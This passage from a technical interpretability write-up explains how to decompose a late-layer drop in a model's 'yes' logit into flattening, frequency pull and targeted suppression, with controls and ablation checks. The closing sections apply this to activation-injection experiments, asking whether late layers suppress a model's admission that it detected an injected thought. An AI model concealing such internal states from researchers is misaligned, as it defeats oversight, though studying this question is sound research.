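centred z′(v) = β × centred z(v) + γ × centred f(v) + r(v)

f(v) is the log frequency defined earlier. The slope β estimates the scale factor, γ estimates the strength of the frequency pull (called λ earlier), and r(v) is the residual for token v.

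Subtracting one token's equation from another's gives the change in their log-odds:

change in log-odds of a against b = (β − 1) × (z(a) − z(b)) + γ × (f(a) − f(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))

The three parts add up exactly to the final-layer change. The table shows the formula applied to the five-token example, where "yes" leads "no" by 2 before the change. The last row is a new case in which the late layers multiply all logits by 0.7, apply a frequency pull of 0.3 and lower "yes" by 0.8.

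| | Total change, "yes" against "no" | Scale | Frequency | Answer-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits halved | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "yes" lowered by 1.295 | −1.295 | 0 | 0 | −1.295 |
| Frequency pull | −1.062 | 0 | −1.062 | 0 |
| All three together | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

In the mixed case, P(yes) falls from 0.865 to 0.512. This is partly suppression, because a downward push specific to "yes" accounts for 47% of the drop in its log-odds relative to "no".

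Most of this method's components come from published work. According to Mattei and Loureiro, Cox used a slope of this kind in 1958, testing whether β = 1 to check that a binary classifier's probabilities vary by the right amount. Engineers later added offsets. The most general version, matrix scaling, is the linear adjustment Wz + b discussed earlier. Without its residual, the three-part fit is a special case of matrix scaling in which W is β times the identity matrix and b is proportional to log frequency. The frequency list comes from Stolfo and colleagues.

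The closest published relative of the slope comes from research on training. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) alters input images to make a model's predictions less certain, and measures how closely the resulting change in the logits resembles pure flattening. Its coefficient is

κ = −(covariance of the logit change with the earlier logits) / (variance of the earlier logits)

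with each token weighted by its earlier probability. For a change from z to z′, 1 − κ is the least-squares estimate of β with those weights.

None of these papers fits scale and frequency together to the change between two layers, or leaves the suspected answer out of the fit. Both steps follow from ordinary least squares, but their usefulness for interpreting late drops in real models still needs testing.

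### Leaving the answer out

The regression has to estimate β and γ from tokens other than the answer, because a change specific to the answer would otherwise distort the estimates. The fits below show how large the distortion can be when the late layers' only change is to lower "yes" by 1.295, so the true β is 1. They include a constant but omit the frequency term, which has little effect here (including it would change the first β to 0.86).

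| Tokens in the fit | β | Residual of "yes" | Residual of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, equal weights | 0.87 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| All five, weighted by earlier probability | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| All except "yes" | 1 | −1.295 | 0 |

Fitting all five tokens with equal weights gives a β of about 0.87, which falsely indicates flattening. "Yes" is the highest point, so pushing it down tilts the fitted line. The residual for "yes" then contains less than half of the real push, and "no" appears to get a boost that never happened.

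Weighting by earlier probability makes this much worse. "Yes" then has 86% of the weight, so the line passes almost exactly through it and its residual is practically zero. The estimated β is 0.51, nearly what it would be if all logits had been halved. A researcher would conclude that the late layers had flattened the distribution, when they had only lowered one token's logit. Probability weights are reasonable for describing a distribution's overall change, as in the study of altered images, but they are unsuitable for testing whether the most probable token changed differently from the others.

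With "yes" left out of the fit, the other four tokens determine the line. None of them moved, so β is 1 and the entire push appears in the residual. The averages used for centring must also leave out "yes". Centring both lists on all five tokens and then fitting a line without a constant through the other four gives a β of 0.96, because the push on "yes" lowered the average of the final logits. A single answer barely affects an equally weighted average over a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, but it can matter in a fit to the few dozen leading tokens.

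Omitting the frequency term can cause the opposite mistake. In the frequency-pull case, the logit of "yes" doesn't change, but a line fitted to the other four tokens without that term has a slope of 1.53 and predicts that "yes" will rise by 2.66 logits. The 2.66-logit shortfall makes an ordinary frequency effect look like strong suppression of "yes".

### Tracing each part to components

Least squares has a property that connects the fit to the identity: if a list of logits is a sum, its fitted coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for the parts. One can therefore take a component's direct contribution to every token's logit, U m / σ_L, and regress it on the same earlier logits and log frequencies with the same weights. This gives every component m its own β_m, γ_m and r_m(a), and for a model with RMSNorm

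β = σ_ℓ / σ_L + Σ β_m, γ = Σ γ_m and r(a) = Σ r_m(a), summing over all later components

This also corrects the misleading first term. In the mixed case above, β = 0.7 could be the sum of a divisor ratio of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.2 from components that strengthen the existing logits. A head that suppresses copying would have a negative r_m(a) when the answer is the copied word. A component that lowers all rare words would have a positive γ_m.

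An entropy neuron would have almost no direct entry of any kind, because it acts through the divisor. The divisor can't be split into one term per component, because squaring a sum produces a cross term for every pair of components. To measure an entropy neuron's influence on β, a researcher has to remove its output from the final state, recompute the logits and repeat the fit.

### Carrying out the fit

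The first step is to choose two layers to compare. The later one is the output, and the earlier one should come from a rule fixed in advance, such as "four layers before the end". If researchers choose the layer where P(yes) peaks, they are more likely to pick one where chance error raised "yes", which exaggerates the later fall. Repeating the fit from several starting layers shows whether the result depends on the starting layer.

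The residual is in units of final logits, so its size depends on the order of events inside the interval. If one layer lowers "yes" by 1.6 and the next halves all logits, the output is the same as if the model had halved the logits first and then lowered "yes" by 0.8. Both sequences give r(yes) = −0.8. Fitting one layer at a time distinguishes the two sequences.

The next step is to remove the answer from the fit, along with its close synonyms and versions with a capital letter or a leading space, since copy suppression in GPT-2 Small lowers variants of a word as well as the word itself. For a yes-or-no question, "no" and its variants should go too, because the model may have singled out either answer. A real vocabulary would still leave many more tokens than unknowns, but the five-token example would leave only three tokens for three unknowns (a constant, β and γ), so the fit would always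 be perfect and uninformative.

Choosing the weights takes more care. With equal weights on the whole Qwen vocabulary, β would be determined mostly by well over 100,000 tokens that have almost no chance of appearing, and the late layers may change their logits differently from those of plausible continuations. With probability weights, one or two tokens can dominate even after the answer is excluded. In the example, "no" would have 86% of the remaining weight. A reasonable compromise is to give equal weight to the few hundred tokens with the highest earlier logits, then check that other cutoffs give similar results. Choosing tokens by their final logits would favour those whose logits happened to rise, making the answer look suppressed by comparison.

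Instead of using least squares, we can choose β and γ to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fitted and final distributions over the remaining tokens. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the corresponding problem with only β, and with labelled examples instead of a target distribution, is convex, so any minimum an optimiser finds is a global one. The same argument applies to β and γ together. This method gives most weight to probable tokens, so it has the same weakness as weighting by probability.

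The frequency list should come from text that resembles the model's training data. Stolfo and colleagues studied token frequency in Pythia partly because its training text was public. For Qwen, whose training text is not public, a researcher would have to count tokens in an open text collection. Further training can also change which word frequencies a model's output reflects. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between its output bias and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. It would therefore make sense to repeat the fit for a chat model with frequencies from chat replies.

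The next step is to compare r(a) with the residuals of matched control tokens. No real change follows the formula perfectly, so every token has some residual, and −1.3 is unusual only if tokens with similar earlier logits and frequencies mostly have residuals much closer to zero. A near-certain "yes" has no match on its own prompt because every other token is far below it, so the fit has to extrapolate. If "yes" is 20 logits above the tokens in the fit, an error of 0.05 in β changes its residual by a full logit. For such a token, the controls have to come from other prompts, where a different word of similar frequency has a similar lead at the same layer.

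The analysis should also report how much the results vary between prompts. β can differ from input to input, so each prompt needs its own fit. The number of tokens in a fit is a poor measure of its reliability, because one unusual feature of a prompt can affect thousands of tokens together. A bootstrap over prompts accounts for this by drawing whole prompts at random with replacement and recalculating the average each time. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain closed ones, does this for its layer-by-layer results, drawing 1,000 resamples from 100 prompts and keeping each prompt's segments together.

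### What the fit cannot separate

Many studies look only at two answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A and B. On a single prompt this gives one log-odds before the change and one after:

final log-odds = β × earlier log-odds + shift

The equation has two unknowns. If the log-odds fall from 4 to 1, β could be 0.25 with no shift, 0.5 with a shift of −1, or 1 with a shift of −3. A fall from 4 to −1 rules out pure flattening, which can't reverse the order, but it doesn't determine β or the shift. To separate them, a researcher needs either other tokens from the same prompt or a regression across many questions, which assumes that β and the shift are the same for every question.

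Recording scores for the full vocabulary takes little extra work, since the model computes them anyway. The fake-news study, *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, reports confidence both for the top token in the whole vocabulary and for A and B alone, rescaled to sum to 1. For the large effects on calibration error, the two measures differed by at most about 0.05, but they disagreed on the direction of one small effect. The agreement on large effects is reassuring about calibration, but it doesn't show that the two-option measure could have distinguished flattening from a change specific to one letter.

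Language models tend to favour common words, so the earlier logits are correlated with token frequency, which creates another ambiguity. If the two were exactly proportional among the tokens in the fit, the data would determine only one combination of β and γ. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the estimates of both become unstable. So does r(a) if the answer doesn't follow the general pattern, for instance because it has a very high logit for such an uncommon word.

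A joint fit is still better than measuring one part at a time. Stolfo and colleagues project the logits onto the frequency list alone to measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through token frequency. That worked for their purpose, but it would be misleading as a general measure of frequency pull. In the five-token example, halving all the logits involves no frequency pull, and the joint fit gives γ = 0, but their projection changes by −0.147 times the frequency list.

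The fit can't recognise a readout artefact either. If the lens overstates "yes" by 2 logits at the earlier layer and the error disappears by the output, r(yes) is −2, the same as for a real push of that size. Errors in the other tokens' earlier logits have a different effect and bring β closer to zero. If these errors are independent of the real values, then on average

estimated β = true β × V / (V + N)

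where V is the variance of the real logits and N the variance of the errors. With V at 4 and N at 1, a model that changed nothing would appear to have flattened its logits to 80%. This artificial flattening can in turn hide a real push, because the line then predicts too low a final logit for a leading answer.

Non-linear compression can also look like suppression. A single β is accurate only if the late layers shrink all differences in proportion, but a curve such as Gemma 2's soft cap shrinks them more at high logits. Suppose four ordinary tokens have logits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 before a cap of 30, and the answer has 20. The line fitted to the four capped values has a slope of 0.945 and predicts 19.1 for the answer. The answer's capped value is 17.5, which leaves a residual of −1.6 even though the cap applies the same function to every token. If the cap is known, fitting the logits from before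 it is applied avoids this problem. If the late layers contain an unknown curve, the best check is again a control token that started equally high, since the same curve would lower it by the same amount.

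## Controls and interventions that test the explanation

The three-part fit can show that "yes" fell further than comparable tokens, but it can't show why. The early "yes" may have been an error of the readout, or its probability may have moved to the capitalized token "Yes". A component that lowers "yes" may only be removing something an earlier layer wrote. Better readouts and controls can rule out many such explanations, and changing the model's internals can test those that remain.

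### The tuned lens

The logit lens works only if intermediate states already use the coordinates that the unembedding was trained to decode. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by the covariance of their states, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, the covariances differed more between layers that were farther apart, and they report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. The lens can also be strongly biased toward certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence between the lens's average distribution over ordinary text and the model's was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

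Their tuned lens converts the state before reading it:

tuned-lens logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ translates one layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair, and the model's weights don't change. Training chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

average of D_KL(model's output ‖ tuned-lens output at layer ℓ)

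over a large sample of text, where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The target is the model's own output, not the correct next token, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't use. The result was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer.

Training a lens to match the model's final output can hide a late fall. Suppose the last four layers of a model flatten its predictions on ordinary text. A lens at layer 60 can match the output best by flattening too. Its b_ℓ term can do this by lengthening the state in directions that the unembedding ignores, as an entropy neuron does. The lens can also learn a fixed offset against "yes" or a pull toward common words. The curve for "yes" would then be level over the last four layers, even though those layers lowered "yes", because the lens had already applied the change at layer 60.

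If a fall appears under the logit lens and vanishes under the tuned lens, it could be an artefact or a real change that the late layers make routinely. A fall under both lenses is harder to dismiss, because the tuned lens could not predict it from the state at layer 60. Later attention heads may have caused it by bringing in information from elsewhere in the prompt. But the tuned lens may also fail on states unlike those it was trained on, such as activations that a researcher has altered. When Belrose and colleagues tested Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B, on a set of chat conversations, a lens trained on the original LLaMA worked about as well as one trained on Vicuna. This suggests that a lens can remain reliable after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the lens works on altered activations.

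The choice of lens can also change the layer at which an answer seems to arise. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst" in a phrase beginning "best of times". The computation became readable only at layers 9–11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens. The deep layers were readable with either lens. In that model at least, the logit lens was least reliable in the middle of the network, not near the end, where late drops occur.

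Neither lens can show whether the model uses the information a researcher reads with it. *MicroLens* (2026) asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. With a lens that also picks up what a hidden state passes on to later tokens, "Texas" was readable at the city's name and, from layer 23, at the last token. Editing the hidden state at the last token to swap in another state produced that state's capital in at most 8% of the U.S. pairs and 22% of the pairs in a worldwide version. The paper concludes that the model works out the capital from the copy at the city's name. The model might likewise make no use of an early "yes". Testing this takes care because the residual stream carries part of any edit to "yes" straight to the output, even if no later layer reads it.

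### Spelling variants

A model's layers may determine the next word before they determine its capitalization. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, gave a small model the text "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist". Its two leading predictions were " Church" and " church", 0.94 logits apart, a probability ratio of about 2.6 to 1. A modest change in a late layer could reverse their order without changing the word.

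The same could happen with "yes" and "Yes", so anyone who reports a late fall should plot each spelling and their total.

An answer's total probability across its spellings also needs its own prediction under flattening, because flattening can reverse the order of two totals without changing the order of any two tokens. The right procedure is to multiply every logit by the fitted β, apply the softmax, and then add up the probabilities of the spellings. *Sparse Readout Prism* raises a related problem with synonyms and translations, which have separate unembedding vectors even when they mean the same thing. A list of spellings would miss a shift from "yes" to "indeed" or "sí".

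### Contributions that only erase

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers, and followed the output of one attention head in its first layer, L0H2. They measured how much of the head's output b remained in a later state a with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means L0H2's output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers hid L0H2's output from the values that these six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to L0H2.

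Direct logit attribution is misleading here. L0H2 seems to raise the logits of certain tokens, and the later heads seem to lower them. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 across the model's top two predictions. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", L0H2 appeared to raise "bottom" relative to "top". But the same effect appeared when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it can't have depended on the sentence.

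A late head with a large negative contribution to "yes" may be removing stored information that happens to overlap with the "yes" direction. If an earlier component wrote this information before layer 60, the lens shows a high "yes" at that layer and a real fall afterwards, but neither has much to do with the question. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and checking attributions with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run. If the late head removes "yes" just as strongly on a question about geography, it is probably removing stored information. If the head's contribution changes when the researcher hides one earlier component's output from it, the head is erasing that output.

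### Matched tokens and swapped labels

A control token should match "yes" in its earlier lead, its text frequency, and whether it already occurs in the prompt. The last criterion matters because heads like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lower the scores of words that already occur there. Suppose "yes" has a residual of −2.1, and 30 of 200 matched tokens have residuals at least as low. A fall at least that large then occurs for 15% of comparable tokens, so it needs no special explanation.

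Controls matter because late layers often lower the logit of whichever token is ahead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in the late MLP blocks of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, which was tested on simple facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A drop there doesn't suggest that the model was hiding the word "baseball". A late MLP block that lowers "yes" may be doing the same thing, so it is evidence of suppression only to the extent that the block lowers "yes" more than it lowers matched answers.

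Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters can show whether the late layers suppress the word "yes" or the meaning it carries. A researcher can tell the model to answer A for yes and B for no, then exchange the letters on half the trials. If the late layers suppress the word "yes", the late drop should disappear, because the word is no longer an answer. If they suppress admitting an injection, whichever letter means yes should drop. If they suppress the letter A, it should drop whatever it stands for. The letters might weaken the behaviour under study, so a missing late drop is informative only if the early rise still appears in the new format.

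### Large gaps that shrink toward zero

Reversing the question so that the other answer is correct also helps to test for flattening. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, used reversed questions to re-examine an Anthropic experiment. In that experiment, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to a model's residual stream and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. Sridharan suspected that the vector simply made models less sure of their usual "no".

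The study covered 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. In each model, Sridharan injected vectors for 50 concepts at seven positions, from about 14% to 100% of the way through the layers, and at five strengths, giving 1,750 combinations per question. The model had to answer YES or NO to either "Did you detect an injected thought?" or a question such as "Is the Earth flat?" Sridharan measured the YES logit minus the NO logit at the first token of the reply and compared it with the same difference when nothing was injected.

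Sridharan preferred this gap to the number of YES answers because a large shift in the gap may leave the answer unchanged. If the gap moves from −9 to −4, P(YES), counting only YES and NO, rises from 0.01% to 1.8%. A smaller shift, from −2 to 1, raises it from 12% to 73%. A control question with an obvious answer can therefore look unaffected in a count of answers, even if injection moved its gap more than the detection question's.

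On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further toward YES than answers to the factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). Across models, this difference ranged from −2.83 for Qwen-32B to +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B. A further test injected a concept very different from the one in the question, such as "masquerades" instead of "oceans". No model moved significantly further toward YES when the concepts matched than when they differed.

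The next step was to relate each question's average shift to its baseline gap, meaning the gap without injection. In the notation used so far, the line is

shift = (β − 1) × baseline gap + offset

A general push toward YES would move every question by the same amount, giving a slope of zero and a positive offset. Compression gives a slope between −1 and 0, so questions that start further from zero move further back toward it. A slope of −1 would mean injection had overwritten the answer, because the gap afterwards would no longer depend on the question. Sridharan found that the more strongly a model favoured NO at the start, the further it moved toward YES, as expected under compression.

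Baselines also help to explain Qwen-32B's low score. Before injection, its average gap was −2.4 logits on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual questions. Injection shrank these gaps by 0.72 and 3.55 logits. The shift was almost five times as large on the factual questions, but as a share of the starting gap it was 40%, against 30% on the detection question, so most of the difference in raw shifts comes from the different starting gaps.

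The expected answer to all of these questions was NO, so they could not show what happens to a strong YES. Sridharan therefore reversed them, using factual questions like "Is the Earth round?" and changing the detection question to "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A general push toward YES should strengthen the correct YES on the factual questions, while compression should weaken it.

Results for individual models were mixed. In Qwen-8B, Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B, the reversed factual questions moved toward NO, as compression predicts. In Gemma-1B, both kinds of question moved toward YES. In Qwen-14B, the factual questions moved toward NO, but the detection question moved strongly toward YES, so injection made the model more inclined to say there had been no injection. In Mistral-123B, the detection question moved toward NO and the factual ones toward YES. The pattern was much clearer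 when Sridharan plotted all the original and reversed questions together by baseline gap, because large gaps of either sign moved toward zero.

Sridharan's best guess is that injection causes general compression and that particular wordings add their own effects, since a question about a "control trial" may confuse a model. The evidence for compression covers only the gap between YES and NO, because Sridharan did not measure the entropy of the whole distribution or test questions with other kinds of answer. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* also objected that the vector stayed active while the model was answering, which adds noise to the logits. In that paper, the vector is active only during an earlier part of the conversation.

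### From steered runs to layers

Sridharan compared steered runs with unsteered ones, and both readings are real outputs. The study therefore doesn't show that late layers flatten anything, because the vector could have weakened the answer at any depth after the injection. But the same regression can compare two layers within one run. The gap under the lens at layer 60 takes the place of the baseline, and the change from there to the output takes the place of the shift:

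output gap − layer-60 gap = (β − 1) × layer-60 gap + offset + remainder

The slope estimates flattening between YES and NO, the offset estimates a constant shift for or against one of them, and the residual is the part specific to each question. The detection question should be left out of the fit, for the same reason that "yes" was left out of the fit across tokens. The fitted questions should include many with a confident "yes" and many with a confident "no". With only one kind, the data would barely constrain where the line crosses zero, and a fixed offset could look like flattening.

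Errors in the lens readings make the slope overstate the compression. Grouping the questions by their correct answers reduces this problem if the errors are unrelated to the answers. In an invented example, the average gap goes from 8 at layer 60 to 6 at the output for questions whose answer is "yes", and from −10 to −6.6 for those whose answer is "no". The distance between the groups shrinks from 18 to 12.6, so the slope β is 0.7, and the offset is 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4. A detection question with a gap of 5 at layer 60 should then end at 3.9. If it ends at −0.5 instead, flattening and the offset don't explain the other 4.4 logits of the drop.

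### What each intervention should change

Controls show whether "yes" behaves unusually. To find out which part of the model causes the fall, researchers have to change a suspected part and measure the output again. The table gives the results to expect if one process caused the whole fall.

| Intervention | Flattening through the divisor | Frequency pull | Targeted push on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
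| Fix entropy neurons at their average activation | All tokens regain their leads in proportion | The pull remains | "Yes" stays low relative to controls |
| Do the same with the divisor frozen | Almost no recovery | The pull remains | "Yes" stays low relative to controls |
| Fix token-frequency neurons at their average activation | β hardly changes | Common words lose their gains, whatever the question | "Yes" stays low relative to controls |
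| Replace the component with the most negative push on "yes" | No more recovery than with similar components | No more recovery for "yes" than for equally common words | "Yes" recovers and controls do not |
| Remove only that component's "yes" direction | Little recovery beyond that of controls | Little recovery beyond that of equally common words | Most of the recovery remains |

**Freezing the divisor** is informative only when combined with another change. If a researcher just replaces the final RMSNorm divisor with the smaller one from layer 60, every logit difference grows by the same factor. A leading "yes" then gains probability regardless of what caused its fall, and no token changes rank. A useful test compares the effects of the same change with the divisor free and with it frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

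The GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm offer a stricter test because their divisors are fixed. If the late drop persists in these models, it can't depend on changes in the final divisor. But the models were also trained further to adapt to the removal, so if the drop disappears, that training could be the reason.

**Replacing a component** means substituting its average output or its output on another prompt. For a yes-or-no question, a good choice is a prompt with the same format and a similar layer-60 lead for "yes", but a different subject. If the component was pushing against "yes" because of the subject, the replacement should remove that push and leave the rest of the computation largely intact. Replacing many late components at once is less informative. Setting all later updates to zero reproduces the logit lens by definition, so the early "yes" would return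 whatever the explanation, even if the drop were a readout artefact.

**Removing one direction** is more selective. Let d be the vector for "yes" in U minus the average vector of the control tokens. The component's output m becomes

m′ = m − ((d · m) / (d · d)) × d

With the divisor fixed, m′ has no direct effect on "yes" relative to the average control. The rest of the component's output stays the same, including any part in directions the unembedding ignores. If replacing the whole component restores "yes" but removing this direction does not, the component must lower "yes" indirectly, through the divisor or later components.

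For a component in the last MLP block, the immediate effect of removing the direction d follows from arithmetic, so it can't independently confirm the attribution. Checking whether the same removal affects other prompts is more informative. If the component is in an earlier layer, later components can respond to the edit, so the experiment also measures their response. Removing d will also raise the scores of tokens closely related to "yes", because their vectors overlap with d.

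### Why random controls are necessary

An intervention can change an answer simply by disrupting the model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Birardi and Paulo used Gemma-2-2B and a second network that breaks the model's MLP computations into features, such as one that responds to "Texas". They traced how these features influence an answer, then tried to swap one fact for another. For a question about Dallas, they might subtract twice the normal contribution of features related to Texas and Austin, then add 20 times the normal contribution of features related to another state and its capital.

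They repeated each swap with three random sets of features. Each random set had as many features in each layer as the chosen set, but none from the groups they had linked to a concept in that task.

| Task | Original answer gone: chosen features | Original answer gone: random features | New answer appeared: chosen features | New answer appeared: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
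| Authors | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Random features removed the original answer nearly as often as chosen features in the state capitals task, and more often in the other three tasks. Without the random sets for comparison, a 92.8% success rate would have looked like proof that the researchers had found the features behind the answer. The chosen features did better only at making the new answer appear.

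Birardi and Paulo explain that removing an answer requires only enough disruption, while installing a particular new one requires features that represent it. But each swap also included the 20-fold amplification, so these figures don't show how often subtraction alone would remove an answer. In one part of the analysis, the automatic check also counted some correct answers as failures because of differences such as "St. Paul" and "Saint Paul".

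When a researcher tests whether "yes" recovers from a late drop, disrupting almost any component could raise it somewhat. "Yes" may trail "no" at the output, and Sridharan's results suggest that disturbances tend to shrink such gaps. The random comparison should therefore use components of the same kind and layer, with replacements that change the residual stream by a similar amount. Checking whether "yes" passes "no" is an even better test, because shrinking the gap can't put "yes" ahead.

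Among several hundred late heads and MLP blocks, one will have the most negative contribution to "yes" by chance, even if none specifically suppresses that answer. Researchers should therefore choose the component using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. If they also search for the best strength or replacement, they should run the same search for the random components, as Birardi and Paulo did for random feature sets when they looked for better amplification strengths.

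### How self-repair distorts an ablation

Even a well-controlled ablation can mismeasure a component's effect, because the rest of the model may compensate. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before. Late MLP blocks that had lowered the score also lowered it less. A layer's direct contribution therefore poorly predicted the effect of ablating it, except in the late layers.

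Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the discrepancy for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Part of this repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. With S for the final divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor afterwards, an ablation that affects nothing else gives

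change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually shortens the residual vector, so the divisor shrinks and all remaining logits grow. Suppose the answer's centred logit is 15 and S/S′, the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, is 1.02. Removing a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

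On the tokens where a head mattered most, the change in the divisor compensated for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. The result also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia 160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

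Other repair comes from neurons that normally erase part of the head's contribution and stop doing so when that contribution is missing. On a given token, a few neurons often account for much of this repair, but they change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head even though the head had been helping.

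When the ablated component is a suppressor, compensation tends to reduce the recovery of "yes". Another negative head may have a stronger effect once the first is ablated, as L11H10 does in GPT-2 Small when L10H7 is ablated. Removing a suppressor can also lengthen the residual vector, because the suppressor was opposing something already in the stream. The larger divisor then shrinks the recovery. If "yes" has a logit of 15 and the component lowered it by 2, a 4% fall in S/S′ reduces the gain from 2 to 1.32. A small recovery after ablation therefore doesn't rule out strong suppression.

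Rushing and Nanda advise freezing the normalization, patching only the path of interest, or avoiding zero ablation. For a late drop, it makes sense to measure the suspected component's effect twice. Freezing the normalization divisor and all later components gives its direct push on "yes", and letting everything respond shows how much the output depends on it. If the first effect is large but the second is small, ablating the component together with the later negative heads can show whether those heads compensated for its removal.

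## The late fall of "yes" in experiments on injected concepts

The late fall of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B appears in experiments that test whether a model can detect a change to its own activations. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a December 2025 blog post by Theia Pearson-Vogel (vgel), reported the first version. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later extended the work to more concepts, prompts and models. Their published figures rule out flattening as the only cause of the fall, but leave open whether anything suppresses the detection of an injection.

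### How the experiment works

1. The researchers compute a vector for a concept such as "cat" by comparing the model's activations on requests to talk about cats with its activations on requests to talk about anything.
2. They add this vector to layers 21–42 while the model processes a first user message and a fixed filler reply.
3. They remove the vector and add a second message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought.
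4. They start the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of " yes" and " no" as the next token.

The text is the same with and without injection, and the vector is no longer active when the model answers. Any effect on the answer must therefore come through the attention keys and values that the model stored during the first turn.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. In some versions, the first message includes the abstract of Anthropic's paper on injected thoughts and an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states.

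| Prompt | Injected concept | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | cat | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.25 |
| No explanation | bread | 0.150% | 0.193% | 0.26 |
| With explanation | cat | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With explanation | bread | 0.757% | 20.2% | 3.5 |

These are vgel's figures. The log-odds compare "yes" with "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' average over nine concepts rose from 0.8% to 39.9% with the explanation.

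Injection has a much smaller effect on unrelated questions. When the correct answer was obviously "no", injecting "cat" raised the average P(yes) from 0.001% to 0.005%. This is a rise of about 1.6 in log-odds, compared with 5.0 on the detection question with the same vector and explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, these raised P(yes) by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors.

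Injection does more here than weaken the model's usual "no", though Sridharan suspected it did only that in a related experiment. Shrinking the lead of "no" can't put "yes" ahead, but "yes" led in the "cat" case with the explanation. vgel also tried injecting at layers 18–33, a range chosen to raise "yes" as much as possible for "cat". P(yes) then reached 73% for "bread", which wasn't used to choose the range.

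Under the logit lens, "yes" starts rising toward its peak only near layer 48, several layers after the last injected one, and peaks at layers 58–62. The original post describes two rises. The first, at layers 46–52, occurs only with the explanation and a strong injection. The second begins at layer 52 and also occurs, more weakly, without an injection. vgel suggests that the second rise reflects a more sensitive but less accurate process, and warns that the lens can mislead.

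### Why flattening alone cannot explain the fall

The published averages alone show that "yes" and "no" changed places in some runs. The 39.9% is an average over 90 runs, with ten versions of the vector for each of the nine concepts. If P(yes) had been at least 50% in 72 runs, the average would have been at least 40%, so P(yes) was below 50% in at least 19 runs.

The average peaked close to 100%. The paper's text gives no exact value, but if the peak average was at least 95%, at most nine runs were at or below 50% at that point. In that case, P(yes) must have fallen from above 50% to below it in at least ten runs.

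The lens curve adds up five versions of "yes", including capitalized ones and the Chinese "是". Flattening can't have reversed the order of "yes" and "no" here, although it can reverse the order of such totals. At the output, " yes" and " no" have nearly all the probability in vgel's figures, so " no" leads whenever P(yes) is clearly below 50%. Flattening lowers the leading token's probability, so if it were the only cause of the fall, " no" would have had an even larger share at the peak, and all versions of "yes" together would have had less than 50%.

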